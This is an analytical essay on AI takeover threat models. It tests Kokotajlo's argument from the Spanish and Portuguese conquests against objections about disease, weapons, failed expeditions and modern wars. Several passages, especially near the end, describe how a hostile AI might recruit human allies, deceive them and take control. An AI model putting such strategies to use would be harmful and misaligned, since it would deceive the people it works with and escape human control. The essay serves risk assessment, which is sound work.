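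The child is a weak example because a toddler, unlike an adult, can't follow an argument and so can't be misled by one. Chaos also matters less in a conversation than in a long chain of events. Someone talking to you finds out within seconds whether the last sentence worked and can change the next one, as the pinball player corrects the ball after each bounce. Con artists do this without modelling their victims' neurons.

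Joel Brenner, who once led American counterintelligence policy, goes much further in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026). He says that existing AI can change people's political views and has persuaded people to take their own lives. The suicides count against any claim that AI can't persuade people to act against their interests, but they don't show that it does so more reliably than a skilled human manipulator, which is what the prediction is about. They also tend to involve people who were already vulnerable, and an AI that needed help from a particular laboratory manager or general couldn't choose its victim so freely.

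Most plans wouldn't require anything so extreme (one might need only a well-paid courier), so the prediction could be completely correct and still give little protection.

### Opponents who react

Brenner otherwise doubts how much AI can foresee. He argues that a better mind won't make wars and crises predictable, because the necessary information is often missing or false and governments change their plans in response to each other. In 1962, American spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts decided that the Soviet Union hadn't put offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system that learned only from the past would tend to make the same mistake.

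A hostile AI would face these problems too. Its plan might depend on how a government would behave in a kind of emergency that had never happened before, while that government and its rivals used AI systems to forecast the same events. An AI that thought faster than its opponents could adjust sooner when they surprised it, but it would still have to find out what they had done.

However, several of Brenner's examples are about defenders who failed to see an attack coming. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt wouldn't cross the Suez Canal, despite plenty of evidence that it was about to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to practise for an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought one too unlikely. Neither attacker had a superhuman planner. If the future is hard to predict, that hurts defenders at least as much as an attacker who chooses when to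 strike.

Surprise has limits, though. Japan caught the United States off guard at Pearl Harbor, but the United States had far more factories and oil, and Japan lost the war less than four years later.

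## What small forces that conquered empires show

Some attackers have won from a far weaker position than Japan's. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI might take over the world without overwhelming power. Kokotajlo was answering people, including Grace and Christiano, who thought a single AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined. One version of their argument is that China is far more capable than any person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than the best human to do it.

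### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. The Spaniards came back in May 1521 with a huge native army, and the city fell that August.

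Francisco Pizarro reached the still larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war and agreed to meet him. Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa's attendants, took Atahualpa prisoner and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Some Inca generals then helped the Spaniards take the capital, Cuzco. A later puppet emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the city.

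Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out in 1506 to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the ocean's most important ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. In 1513 he failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and he gained firm control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Afonso's success when he says that Afonso completed the plan by 1513.

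| Commander | European soldiers | Time taken | What he left unconquered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | About 500 at first | 28 months to take Tenochtitlan | Many Maya, whose last independent city fell in 1697 |
| Pizarro | 168 at first | About a year from capturing the emperor to taking Cuzco | An Inca state that lasted until 1572 |
| Afonso | Usually about 1,000 | Seven to nine years | Aden, and the large empires inland |

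Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world despite four disadvantages:

1. It has a tiny fraction of the world's resources.
2. Its technology and its strategic and diplomatic cunning are better than its opponents', but not much better.
3. It knows very little about the place it is invading.
4. Its members are fighting among themselves.

Cortés, for example, had heard only rumours of a rich empire when he set out. He also had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Pizarro's followers fought a civil war during the conquest, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

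Kokotajlo went further in a comment under the post. He was fairly convinced that an AI could take over the world even if it surpassed the best humans only as much as they surpass the average person, though it might take a small group of such AIs. An AI like this would be close to mildly superhuman, so his argument challenges the view that only a vastly superior mind could gain control.

### A thousand Spaniards and eighty thousand allies

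Cortés started with a tiny force, but he had a large army by the time he took Tenochtitlan. By Kokotajlo's figures, the final assault involved about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards made up about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been roughly equal in size.

The historian Matthew Restall sees the Spanish conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples, according to a Publishers Weekly review of his 2003 book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. The people of Tlaxcala, who became Cortés's main allies, wanted to bring down an empire they hated. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, people in the region felt loyal to their own city-state and had little reason to defend the empire that taxed them.

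Kokotajlo accepts how much the allies mattered and builds his theory on it. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later in 2020, he described a military takeover as a process of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror doesn't have to defeat all rivals at once. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, and some rivals change sides without a fight.

A modest advantage at each step of this process could make the whole plan much more likely to work. A force of 500 that doubles eight times becomes 128,000. If each doubling has a 70% chance of success, the force gets through all eight about 6% of the time. If skill raises that chance to 90%, it gets through 43% of the time, about seven times as often. But each doubling also gives opponents a chance to notice the plan and stop it.

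The allies had their own plans. The Spaniards later broke many of their promises, but they ruled largely through local nobles and existing systems of tribute and labour. Tlaxcala also kept special privileges. A participant in the online discussion of Kokotajlo's talk noted that direct Spanish control took an extremely long time to establish.

### How much disease did

In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the researcher Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox and other diseases from across the Atlantic killed enormous numbers of people who had no immunity to them. By one estimate Barnett quoted, smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed out that Europeans conquered little of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Many African societies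 had technology no better than the Incas', but Africans had immunity to these diseases.

Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by 90%, a force that seemed to have beaten an enemy 10,000 times its size would have beaten one 1,000 times its size, which would still be astonishing. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because nobody knows who is in charge and the survivors are ill, grieving and short of food.

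The objection persuaded Kokotajlo to add a caveat that his lessons held at least "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. In a later review of the post, he said the criticism about disease seemed to have been "pretty wrong".

The order of events in Mexico partly supports him. Smallpox arrived in 1520, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and won over the Tlaxcalans, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. But it also struck before the final siege. After reading one of the histories, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than 10% and possibly more than 50%. By that estimate, smallpox could still have decided the war.

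Disease mattered even more in Peru. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor in about 1526 and then his chosen heir. Their deaths led to the civil war that was ending when Pizarro arrived. Without the epidemic, Pizarro would probably have met a united empire under an experienced ruler. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common, so an invader who needs one may not have to wait long.

Kokotajlo's best answer to Barnett is that Afonso succeeded without the help of plague or civil war. Barnett replied that Afonso took trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo pointed out that Malacca was a city-state with many more people and soldiers than Afonso had. Both are right about the facts. Afonso's conquests show that a small force can defeat much larger ones without help from disease, but he didn't bring down an empire of millions, and the two commanders who did, Cortés and Pizarro, were helped by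 epidemics.

### Better weapons or better practice

Historians also disagree about whether the technological advantage was as modest as Kokotajlo says. One commenter quoted a military historian who thinks Native American armies were thousands of years behind in technology. He thinks horses, steel and disciplined formations might each have been enough to win, and a Roman legion that reached Mexico could probably have conquered it.

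Restall gives technology a smaller part. According to SuperSummary, he thinks guns were of little use because cannon were hard to move and damp air spoiled the gunpowder. He thinks the steel sword gave the Spaniards their real advantage, and the other factors he lists are disease, divisions among native peoples and different customs of war. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, finds Restall less convincing on weapons than on how native people responded to the invasion. Kokotajlo adds that many Spaniards swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped out the Spaniards several times.

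Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, argue that even a slight military advantage was decisive against societies cut off from the rest of the world's technology. India wasn't cut off, and its armies had firearms and steel swords. Subrahmanyam and Parker say that a force the size of Pizarro's, 168 men with 67 horses, could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire as his brought down the Incas. The Portuguese did better at sea, where their ships carried heavy guns, and in the forts they built to defend what they had taken.

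The political scientist J. C. Sharman denies that Europeans had any general military superiority before the Industrial Revolution. His article *Myths of military revolution* attributes their expansion in that period to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference towards powerful states they could not have beaten. According to the London Review Bookshop, his book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) adds disease in the Americas and the fact that many Asian rulers cared little about war and trade at sea. Kinkel's (2019) review of the book describes the theory Sharman rejects, in which guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to field larger, better-trained armies, which made Europe dominant. According to StrategyPage's review, Europeans in this period built large land empires only in the Americas and mostly held small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia.

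If Sharman is right, a weak newcomer can gain a great deal by taking what the strong don't value and deferring to them on the rest. An AI could gain influence the same way, by doing work that people were happy to hand over. But Europeans took about three centuries to gain what they did this way.

Kokotajlo also attributes the conquests to cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience. Spain and Portugal had spent more than a century learning to recruit local allies, find interpreters and seize rulers. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, while the Incas had apparently never heard of it.

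Kokotajlo later found a case that seemed to fit. When the American navy came in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, the Japanese government already knew from the Dutch that the ships were coming, and its leader stayed well away from the visitors. Japan then modernised and kept its independence. Kokotajlo admits that greater unity within Japan, or less greedy visitors, may explain more of the outcome.

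But experience is different from intelligence, and nobody has shown that Cortés was cleverer than the Aztec emperor. The conquests are evidence of what better weapons and more practice can do, and an AI would have no practice at taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests only that "perhaps" greater intelligence would have the same benefits. The chess results and forecasting contests test that idea more directly, because the stronger side is better at choosing moves or predicting events.

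### The expeditions that failed

Three famous successes could be misleading if many similar attempts failed. Kokotajlo expected this objection and argues that three such conquests by people from the same small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have a long list of failures. When he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be another case, and he then found Afonso.

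That was a good way to test whether more successes existed, but Kokotajlo was not searching for failures. When someone asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that attempts to conquer India had probably failed too.

Other expeditions suffered worse defeats than that. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors routed a Spanish expedition to Yucatán, and its leader, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, died of his wounds. In *Los conquistadores*, Restall and Fernández-Armesto (2013) begin with Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, whom they consider a better example than Cortés because he is less famous. He set out for the interior of Colombia in 1536 with about 800 Spaniards, and only he and 196 others survived the journey. He then played local chiefs off against each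 other and came home with gold and emeralds. His expedition of 1569–72 failed, killing nearly 500 Spaniards and 1,500 native people, and he died in debt.

The type of opponent also mattered. Alistair Hennessy notes in a paper for the British Academy that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomads and peoples of the jungle stayed unconquered for centuries. An invader who captured an emperor could give orders through him, but the Maya had no single ruler to capture. Today's world has nearly 200 governments, so in this respect it is more like the Maya. It would become more like the Incas if most of those governments relied on the same few AI systems.

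A better-armed force can also lose its advantage when someone else supplies the enemy. According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, Portugal sent 400 musketeers to help Ethiopia in 1541, and together they defeated the Muslim leader Ahmad. He then got 900 musketeers and ten cannon from the Ottomans, and in August 1542 he beat the Portuguese and killed 200 of them, including their commander. The survivors helped the Ethiopians defeat and kill him the next year. An AI with a small lead would have a similar problem if a rival company gave its opponents a system almost as good.

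These failures lower the odds for any one attempt, but the successes still matter. Spain was safe across an ocean, so after one expedition failed, another could try. If 14 independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be just over half. Hostile AI systems might also get several attempts, although people would learn from the first and could shut down similar systems.

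### Rich armies that lost

Wars that the weaker side won can support either view. They show that wealth and weapons don't settle the result, which helps Kokotajlo's case, but also that it is hard for a better-equipped outsider to control a population.

The United States had more than half a million soldiers in Vietnam in 1969, and far more aircraft and money than its enemies. It withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam captured Saigon two years later. The North had weapons from the Soviet Union and China and knew the country. Its leaders were skilled at avoiding battles on American terms and willing to accept losses that American voters would not. The Americans could also end the war by going home. A hostile AI would have no voters and might have nowhere to retreat to, so humans could not safely count on it giving up.

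The American invasion of Afghanistan is a closer parallel to the conquistadors' campaigns. In late 2001 a few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers, working with Afghan fighters and supported by heavy bombing, brought down the Taliban government in about two months. As in Mexico, a small group of outsiders with better weapons joined a local war and changed its outcome. But even with an enormous technological lead and the world's largest economy, the United States spent 20 years trying to keep an allied government in power, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

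Winning battles in Afghanistan took superior arms and useful allies, but keeping power depended on how many Afghans would fight for the new government after the Americans left. An attacker would have to solve the problem of keeping power only if it wanted to rule rather than just destroy things.

At least one company has conquered an empire. In his exchange with Barnett, Kokotajlo mentions the Battle of Plassey in 1757, in which Britain's East India Company defeated a much larger Indian army, partly by making a secret deal with one of the enemy's generals. Over the next century, the company came to control most of India. Grace argues that people mostly keep corporations within bounds, and the East India Company is an exception, though its conquest took a century and had the British state behind it.

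### How well the comparison fits AI

Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso wanted to rule people, tax them or control their trade, so they needed living workers and customers. The epidemics killed far more people than the conquerors meant to kill, but millions of descendants of the Aztecs and Incas are alive today. The conquests are therefore evidence about loss of control, but they provide little evidence about extinction. Cortés also took more than two years to capture one city in one region, so his success is weak evidence that a superhuman mind could take over the whole world in that time.

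Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the most important moment is when people can no longer change the outcome, which may come long before they lose power. A slow conquest could therefore be more dangerous than it looks. But the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital more than a year after the landing, so they probably still had a chance at that point.

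A coup would be quicker than a conquest, because whoever takes over a government also gets its army and officials, but each coup would give the plotters only one country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that plotters have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could stop other forces from intervening. It suggests that a small group with sole access to advanced AI could use it to plan strategy, write propaganda or seize control of military robots.

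An AI would have some advantages that the conquistadors lacked, and would lack some that they had.

| | Conquistadors | A hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcements | Weeks or months away by ship | New copies in minutes, if it has the chips |
| Talking to possible allies | Through a few interpreters | With millions of people at once, in their own languages |
| Experience | More than a century of similar conquests | None, though it could read about all of them |
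| Home base | Safe across an ocean | Computers that its opponents may own |
| What the opponents know | The Incas had not heard about Mexico | News of an attack could spread in minutes |
| What the opponents have | No steel weapons or horses in Mexico and Peru | AI systems of their own |

The first two rows matter most if people are already divided. Kokotajlo imagines a war between humans who follow AI advisers and humans who don't. The group with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge. People would do the fighting for their own reasons, as the Tlaxcalans did, so the AI systems would not need an army of robots.

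That plan would work much less well for an AI that wanted everyone dead. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they expected to be better off afterwards, and nobody who understood a plan to kill all humans could expect that. The AI would have to deceive its allies until the end, as Cortés deceived his about who would rule. It would also need their labour until machines could replace them, so it could not safely kill them as soon as they won the war.
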